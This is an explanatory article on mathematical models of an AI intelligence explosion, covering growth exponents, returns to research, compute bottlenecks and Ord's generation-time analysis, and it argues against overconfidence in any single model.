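# Using several models of an intelligence explosion at once, and the risk of overconfidence in choosing one

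## What an intelligence explosion is and how a model of it can be wrong

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, and progress in AI keeps accelerating as a result. Researchers have built many mathematical models of this process. Some lead to an explosion, some to a burst of fast progress that fades, and some to very little change. Forecasters have to decide what to do with these different models, and those who settle on one too early can become far more confident than the evidence allows.

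Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human help. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Takeoff is the passage from AI that can automate AI research to AI far more capable than the best humans. Researchers use the models to try to forecast its speed.

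### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In an earlier version, Good (1962), people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend more to reach that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, teach the result about its own construction, and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

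At an AI company, researchers devise training methods, write code and run experiments to produce a better AI system. If AI systems do that work, the better system also does the next round of work better, which creates a feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI uses robots to build more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. This is why there is particular interest in a software intelligence explosion, which would run on better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

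Part of the software loop is already operating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Why automation is not enough

Good was wrong to say "unquestionably", because AI systems could keep designing better successors without causing an explosion. Suppose the first AI-designed system is 20% better at research than its predecessor, the next is 10% better than the first, the one after that 5% better, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. AI does all the work and every generation is better than the last, but however long this continues, no system will be even 50% better than the one the series started from.

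Gains might shrink like this because ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. They give bottlenecks as the other reason. A tireless automated researcher still has to wait for experiments to run, and the computing power for experiments may not grow as fast as the supply of ideas to test.

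Sceptics have argued this point with examples from computing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives a mathematical example in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Self-improvement then continues for ever, but intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly.

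The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. Those odds have grown exponentially. So the examples show that an explosion would not "unquestionably" happen, but they don't show that it is impossible.

Nor does early success prove the opposite. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Forethought likewise expects a speed-up when AI first takes over a loop, after which progress may slow down again if the loop is too weak. (A speed-up that stops accelerating could still be dramatic. If AI research ran at a constant ten times its human pace, every year would bring a decade of progress.)

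### The simplest model

Whether the gains shrink or grow is a question of quantity, and that is where models come in. A model of takeoff consists of a quantity that stands for AI capability or efficiency, an equation for how fast that quantity changes, and numbers to put into the equation. Call the quantity A. The simplest equation in wide use is

rate of progress = k × A^p

Here k sets the overall pace. The exponent p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly progress so far feeds back into further progress: when A rises by 1%, the rate of progress rises by about p%. (Ord and some other authors write this exponent as r, a letter that also serves in this field for a different number, the returns to research.)

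The behaviour depends on whether the exponent p is above or below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the equation gives the following.

| p | First four doublings, in months | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | a straight line |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | faster than a line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | exponential |
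| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | faster than exponential; infinite after about 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | faster than exponential; infinite after 24 months |

If p is below 1, A never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate falls, which modellers describe as progress fizzling out. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If p is above 1, A doubles faster and faster, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity.

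Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity of this kind to reach infinity. The usual reading is that the curve may fit well for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, until a limit missing from the equation takes over. Writers differ in how they use the term "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth to infinity in finite time, and call the weaker condition, that p is above 1 for the time being, "self-sustaining acceleration".

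The equation also shows exactly where the gap in Good's argument is. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, p is the sum of two effects: the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, and the effect of better AI on the amount of research that gets done, which automation adds. Suppose the first effect is 0.2. AI does research whether automation contributes 0.6 or 0.9, but progress fizzles in the first case, where p is 0.8, and accelerates in the second, where p is 1.1.

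Deciding what A should measure is harder than it seems. Many modellers use A for the efficiency of AI software, the amount of capability that a given amount of computing power provides, because efficiency has natural units and intelligence has none. The value of p depends on this choice. If A grows exponentially, its p is 1, but the logarithm of A then grows linearly, so its p is 0. Two modellers can therefore assign different exponents to the same improvement in AI systems without either making a mistake.

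### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

A model like this can fail because its numbers are off or because the equation itself has the wrong form. Granger Morgan, an engineer who studies risk and public policy, made this distinction for a workshop on expert judgement in *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2006). Under parameter uncertainty, analysts know the relevant variables and how they relate but lack the values of key coefficients. Under model uncertainty, which some fields call structural uncertainty, they are not sure what the variables are or how they relate, so they don't know whether the model has the right equation, causes and units. Morgan judged that model uncertainty often matters at least as much as parameter uncertainty and is much harder to deal with.

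The Monte Carlo method is a standard way to handle parameter uncertainty. The analyst gives each unknown number a range, draws values at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results becomes the forecast. This forecast leaves out some of what the analyst does not know, even though it can look complete, as a small example shows.

Suppose an analyst uses the equation above with A starting at 1, believes that p lies between 1.1 and 2 and k between 0.5 and 2 per year, and runs the model ten thousand times. The time A takes to become infinite ranges from six months to twenty years. But A becomes infinite in every run, so the analyst reports a 100% probability of a singularity.

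The equation's form assumes that improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain feeding back at once. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can contribute. Suppose this generation time is fixed at three months, and A jumps at the end of each round by the amount that the old rate of progress would have produced. With p at 2 and k at 1, the continuous version reaches infinity after exactly one year, while the stepwise version reaches about 3.7 after one year and about 3,200 after two. In the stepwise version, A grows very fast but stays finite at every date, because any stretch of time contains only finitely many rounds and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves more generally that with a fixed generation time, no value of p produces a singularity.

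So the same ranges for p and k give a probability of 100% under one equation and 0% under the other. No number of runs of the first equation could have revealed this.

The analyst could reply that the generation time can be added to the model as another number, given a range that includes zero, and drawn at random with the rest. This is a good reply, and the climate model that Morgan helped to build does something similar. It draws its uncertain coefficients at random and has "switches" that swap in alternative sub-models where the form is in doubt. But modellers can build a switch only for an alternative that someone has thought of. *Towards a definition of climate science* says that structural uncertainties "cannot be studied using only one model".

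Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues warn in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts usually select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data. They write that this leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than they seem.

The warning applies fairly strongly to AI, where researchers dispute the form of the equation itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive improvement as poorly understood and therefore a large source of uncertainty in forecasts. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues involve both kinds of uncertainty. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a general index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%, and they put the figure for recent years at roughly 9%. Better data could change either number, but it would not fix a misspecified model, and they acknowledge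 that the model behind the comparison may be misspecified.

### What a wrong model is good for

All of these models are wrong in some respect, but that alone is no reason to discard them. The statistician George Box wrote that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". In *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, traced the first half to a 1976 article by Box and the full remark to a paper Box presented in 1978. No real data follow a perfectly straight line, but a statistician who assumes they do can often get results that match the world closely enough. Box wrote that since some error is inevitable, the scientist "must be alert to what is importantly wrong".

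Which errors matter depends on what the model is used for. Over the first three months, A grows to 1.33 under the continuous equation above and to 1.25 under the stepwise one, so either would probably do for forecasting next quarter's progress. But the two equations give different answers about whether growth has a finite end point.

A model of takeoff can be useful in several ways. The most demanding is to make forecasts that come close to what happens, as Box's straight lines do. Statisticians can check a straight line against data repeatedly, but nobody has yet watched a takeoff from start to finish. A model can also show what to measure. Ord's analysis, for example, leads to the proposal that AI companies report their generation times. Finally, a model can expose a bad inference. The simple growth equation shows, even to a reader who does not believe it, that an explosion does not follow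 from automation alone.

Researchers disagree about which of these uses current models are good enough for, and they hold four views on what to do with rival models. Some would choose the model they think is best, run it, and adjust its output using their judgement. Others would weight several models and combine their probabilities into one forecast. A third group would use the models to learn which quantities and assumptions matter most, but not to predict dates. A fourth group thinks no current model is good enough to base a forecast on.

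## Models based on what research effort yields

The most widely used models of takeoff build on an equation from economics, published by Charles Jones in 1995, that relates the growth of ideas to the number of people looking for them. The simple growth equation takes the exponent p as given. Jones's equation splits p into two parts that researchers can try to measure: how much progress speeds up when research effort increases, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

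### From human researchers to AI labour

Applied to AI software, the equation is

rate of progress = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is again the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them would pursue the same idea or wait for each other's results, so modellers usually put λ below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.5.

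The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × E^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless E rises too. At a β of 0.25, each doubling of A cuts a fixed team's growth rate by about 16%. For a fixed team, p is 1 − β, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling toward zero. Companies have avoided this by adding people and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

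If AI can do all of the research, a company can run as many automated researchers as its chips allow. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many, so E is proportional to A when the stock of chips is fixed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that AI models use about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

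Putting a multiple of A in place of E gives

rate of progress = constant × A^λ × A^(1−β) = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the simple growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra AI labour adds more to progress than the growing difficulty of ideas takes away. Equivalently, λ/β is above 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

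(A company may also use efficiency gains to train more capable systems, and not only to run more copies of the old ones. Chan and colleagues assume that such gains raise effective research effort in the same proportion, and they acknowledge that this is questionable.)

The numbers p and r are linked by p − 1 = β × (r − 1), so they pass 1 together. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but how sharply it accelerates depends on p. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, then p is also 1.2, and the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about three and a half years. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, then p is only 1.05, and the same increase takes about thirteen years. Someone who mistakes a published r of 1.2 for the growth exponent p could therefore misjudge the timing by about a decade.

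The derivation also inherits the simple equation's assumption of continuous feedback, to which Ord objects.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research. When A grows at a steady percentage rate, E^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate carries over to automated research if AI labour contributes to progress the way human labour did.

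Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, takes this approach. It illustrates the tipping point with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity in the model after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the explosive case the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

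Eth and Davidson drew mostly on empirical estimates of r from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson considered the computer vision estimate the most relevant, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

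Eth and Davidson then adjusted their estimate of r by judgement. The efficiency data leave out new capabilities and most improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Correcting for each omission could perhaps double r, which led them to a best guess of 1–4. But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing quickly, and in a software intelligence explosion it would not grow at all, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to 0.5–2. The conclusion about whether progress would explode therefore depends on two large adjustments, one up and one down, for which there is little data. A companion note, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%.

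Even an r below 1 would allow a period of fast progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings together give a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year.

More recent estimates haven't narrowed the range much. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% intervals span about 0.4 to 3.2 across the three subfields, and two of the intervals include values below 1.

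Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give a p of 1.39. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That λ of 1.4 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, p would be about 1.17 and the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. The data on r do not show which λ is right, because only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady growth.

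Another problem is that research staff and computing power historically grew together, so an estimate can credit researchers with gains that came from having more chips. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upwards, while ignoring improvements made after initial training biases it downwards.

Cunningham and colleagues show how serious the first problem could be. Algorithmic progress has been faster for large AI models than for small ones. They model an extreme version of this pattern, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. A company with a fixed stock of chips would reach that limit and stop improving, however high r had been while it was adding chips. They also give a reason to doubt the extreme version. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and with fixed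 chips they might look for different ones.

### How far a software explosion would go

An r above 1 means that progress would accelerate, but a forecaster can't work out from that alone how much progress there would be before it stopped. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds what is needed to estimate that amount.

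The model starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Research labour jumps 900-fold, but experiments still need chips, so progress speeds up by much less. Davidson and Houlden represent this by making research effort the product of labour^α and compute^(1−α), with α at about 0.5. With compute fixed, the returns to research become αλ/β. (They use the letter p for αλ, which is not the growth exponent.)

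They reach their value for r in steps, starting from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after initial training | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns falling as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

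Because each step involves much guesswork, they let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6. They let the initial speed-up of software progress vary from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They also add a ceiling on software that is 6 to 16 years of AI progress away at recent rates, and make r fall steadily to zero as software approaches it.

They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. They round these figures to 60% and 20%, and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

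The percentages can be checked against the model's assumptions. The model attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up held steady for one year would be enough. The range chosen for the initial speed-up implies a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one year would take a steady 20-fold speed-up, and the same range implies a 17% chance of an initial speed-up at least that large.

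So the assumed initial speed-up alone produces nearly the same one-year figures as the full model. The feedback loop seems to change these figures little on balance, probably because runs in which progress accelerates offset runs in which it slows down. The loop matters much more over short periods. No steady speed-up in the range could produce ten years of progress in four months, but 12% of the full model's runs did.

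Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. The first allowed for the time it takes to retrain each new AI system, which hardly changed the results. The second started the simulation earlier, with AI taking over research gradually, and raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%. It used a higher r and a more distant ceiling because the easy improvements had not yet been made.

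### Whether labour can replace computing power

The exponent α builds in a strong assumption about how well research labour can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Labour can largely replace compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, more of either is of limited use without more of the other. Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes that σ is exactly 1.

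Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in each case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. If σ is 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so αλ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion.

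Davidson and Houlden's median values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and α = 0.5) show how much depends on this. With these values, the long-run growth exponent would be as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | 1.35 | 78% |
| σ equal to 1 | 1.05 | 97% |
| σ below 1 | 0.75 | 119% |

The same λ and β can therefore lead to a sharp explosion, a very slow acceleration or a fizzle. However, a σ below 1 would not rule out a large temporary speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula with a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

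Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use, then examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

They estimated σ in two ways. The baseline version treats total computing power as an input to research. The alternative instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, so an experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The baseline gave a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible, while the alternative gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

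The estimates differ because the two versions use different prices for compute. Over the period, compute took up a growing share of research spending and wages a shrinking one. One version uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages. Compute's share of spending therefore grew as it got cheaper, which means companies were probably using it in place of researchers, and σ comes out above 1. The other version uses the cost of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. If companies spent a growing share on compute even as it got more expensive, they probably could not do without it, and σ comes out near zero.

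A reader who saw only one of the estimates could not tell from its standard error that the other version supports the opposite conclusion. Whitfill and Wu calculate standard errors in two ways, and even with the larger ones, each estimate is more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides. An analyst could therefore have reported good statistical evidence that compute would not prevent an explosion by running only the baseline, or equally good evidence that it would by running only the other version.

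We can't tell from the data which of them is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had almost no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong.

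Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The difference would not matter if the ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The baseline has the better data, but it assumes that total compute is the right measure. If that were true, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, yet it changed the estimate completely. This is some reason to take the compute bottleneck seriously, but not to trust a σ of −0.10.

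### Letting chips and the economy grow

A shortage of compute matters less if AI also helps to produce more of it. Forethought's companion note treats better chip designs and greater chip production as separate feedback loops, each with its own r, and adds the values together. By its rough estimates, r is around 1 for software and well above 1 for chip technology. In chip production, robots that can build more robots would give an r of about 1, and any improvement in the robots would raise it. The note's estimated chance of acceleration rises from about 50% for software alone to about 75% with chip technology added and about 90% with chip production as well.

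Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop a general version of this idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has a network of research sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research.

Such loops can accelerate progress together even if none could alone. Suppose progress in software depends on the level of software with an exponent of 0.8 and on the level of chip technology with an exponent of 0.3, and the same holds for chips with the roles swapped. If chip technology stays fixed, p for software is 0.8 and software's growth rate falls toward zero. If both advance in step, p is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and both growth rates rise. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive a single condition for networks of any size. It compares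 the combined strength of all the loops with the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of the other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This does not contradict the models in which software progress fizzles out, because those models assume only the chips that exist today, while the simulation lets hardware and the economy grow.

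Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that tasks which resist automation do not prevent the explosion if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. But the speed of automation is an input to that result, and Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would hold back progress.

### A test with current AI systems

The models described so far begin at full automation or, in one variant, build up to it. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself with today's partly automated research. In their model, it can if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

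The return to research is the ratio that other authors call r, except that research effort here combines staff, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues take this return to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and computing power. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the index. How much each point adds to research productivity is almost unknown, so they solve for the value it would need to have.

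Their threshold of 15% per point comes from this. If one doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and each point makes research about 15% more productive, then research effort roughly doubles, which is just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer. Anthropic would meet the condition if its research became 15% more productive when it replaced its model Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher.

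Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. They also note that when AI speeds up human tasks, research output tends to rise by less, because human labour accounts for only part of research.

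However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which the effect was growing. Suppose, for illustration, that all of the benefit came from the last eight points and none from the first eight. Each recent point would then have added about 19%, and the loop would already be past the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues list estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows each year by anywhere from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for all kinds of algorithmic progress together. If efficiency had grown tenfold while research effort tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below 9%. The threshold would be higher if research effort has grown faster than they assume, which is likely now that companies devote much more compute to running AI researchers.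 Their finding that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some algorithms than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. If training consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one, even unlimited progress on that one would at most double overall efficiency.

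An experiment by the evaluation group METR fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continued to bring gains. This is evidence against treating adding AI researchers as equivalent to adding human ones, at least for the agents METR tested.

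Each of the results above depends heavily on an assumption that the available data leave open.

| Model | Key assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software responds to AI labour as it did to human labour, with lower returns when chips are fixed | r between 0.5 and 2, so either a fizzle or an explosion |
| Chan and colleagues | Compute is no constraint, and λ is 1.4 | Progress ten times as fast about 1.5 years after full automation |
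| Davidson and Houlden | σ is 1, and automation speeds up software progress 2 to 32 times at the start | About 60% for three years of progress in one year, about 20% for ten |
| Whitfill and Wu, baseline | Research depends on total compute | σ of 2.58, so an explosion is plausible |
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | Research depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models | σ of −0.10, so fixed compute prevents an explosion |
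| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Hardware and the economy grow too, with software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated | Singularity within six years |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The return to research is about 1 | 15% per capability point needed, about 9% estimated and rising |

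## Models based on delays, limits and long-run history

Nearly all the models based on research effort make progress depend on a fixed power of A, and most treat feedback as instant. Other models drop one of these assumptions, or leave out AI research and fit curves to thousands of years of economic growth. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) was the first broad comparison of such work. It covers more than a dozen models and nine meanings of "singularity", from accelerating change to growth that literally reaches infinity.

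Sandberg found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Some economists had chosen their equations to prevent this. One team required that knowledge never reach infinity at a finite date and never start from zero at a finite date in the past, and only a growth exponent of exactly 1 meets both requirements. Sandberg objected that a highly simplified model does not have to hold for all time, so the fact that it eventually reaches infinity is no reason to prefer another equation now.

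### Growth that accelerates but never becomes infinite

Under the simple growth equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from using powers of A and is not true in general. Let the rate of progress be any positive function f(A). Growth is faster than exponential in the long run if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. To find out whether A becomes infinite, one has to add up the time that each small step upward takes:

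time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity

If the steps in A's growth take a finite total time, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity. When A grows at a rate of A², the steps get shorter quickly enough for the total time to be finite. When A grows at a rate of A log A, its proportional growth rate is log A, which also rises without limit, but the total time is infinite. A then keeps accelerating forever but is still finite at every date.

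We can infer little about speed from the word "singularity", as a comparison with a rate of A^1.1 shows. Both curves below start at 2, and log means the natural logarithm.

| Years | A, if the rate is A log A | A, if the rate is A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 168 | 22 |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 97 |
| 4 | 27 quadrillion | 540 |
| 9.3 | a number with about 3,400 digits | infinite |

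After one year, the two curves are almost equal. After four years, the curve without a singularity is about 50 trillion times higher, and the curve with a singularity overtakes it only an instant before becoming infinite.

Ord suggests that a rate of A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from each other. Multiplying the number of researchers by the output of each gives A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. However, duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow zone. Ord would have treated it as little more than a footnote if improvement were continuous.

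### How long each round takes

In practice improvement comes in rounds, and a fixed generation time rules out a singularity. Ord's main theorem covers the case where the generation time can shrink. Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the amount that A gains in it. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite total. In symbols:

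A has a singularity ⇔ Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The generation time must approach zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take one year in total, but if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit.

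If rounds shorten too slowly, A never becomes infinite, however large the gains. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after about two years it has 620 digits but is still finite, as it always will be. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Here A becomes infinite after about a century, but it rises by only about 14 in the first 13 years. The theorem shows whether A eventually becomes infinite, but forecasting the next decade requires the actual lengths and gains of the rounds.

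Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early model in which the rounds do shrink. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years while humans do all the computer science. AI systems then join the work, and the doubling time falls in proportion to the size of the combined community, so it is two years once that community is twice its original size. With c for the size of the community (1 at the start), x for computing power per dollar and R for annual spending on AI researchers, the equations are

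dc/dt = R × x

d(log x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, meaning that one year's spending at the starting price would buy AI equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold over the 11 years in the second case.

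Ord uses a simpler version of the model, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take place by the end of year 4. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months.

| Time | Doublings without a floor | Doublings with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years 9 months | 4 (16 times) | 4 (16 times) |
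| 4 years | infinitely many | 5 (32 times) |
| 5 years | – | 9 (512 times) |

With the floor, growth eventually becomes exponential, with speed multiplying by 16 every year. The two versions are identical for the first 45 months, so no record of computing speeds from that period could show which one is correct. An engineer who knew how long it takes to design and produce a faster chip might be able to tell.

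Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Some feedback loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it, take seconds. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would probably run out if nothing else improved.

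This leads Ord to expect an explosion in phases. At first, AI shortens the rounds and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth may continue at a fast but steady exponential rate before it levels off. The ceiling might be the limit of intelligence itself, or a much lower limit set by silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. A model of accelerating growth could therefore fit the first phase well but fail badly afterwards.

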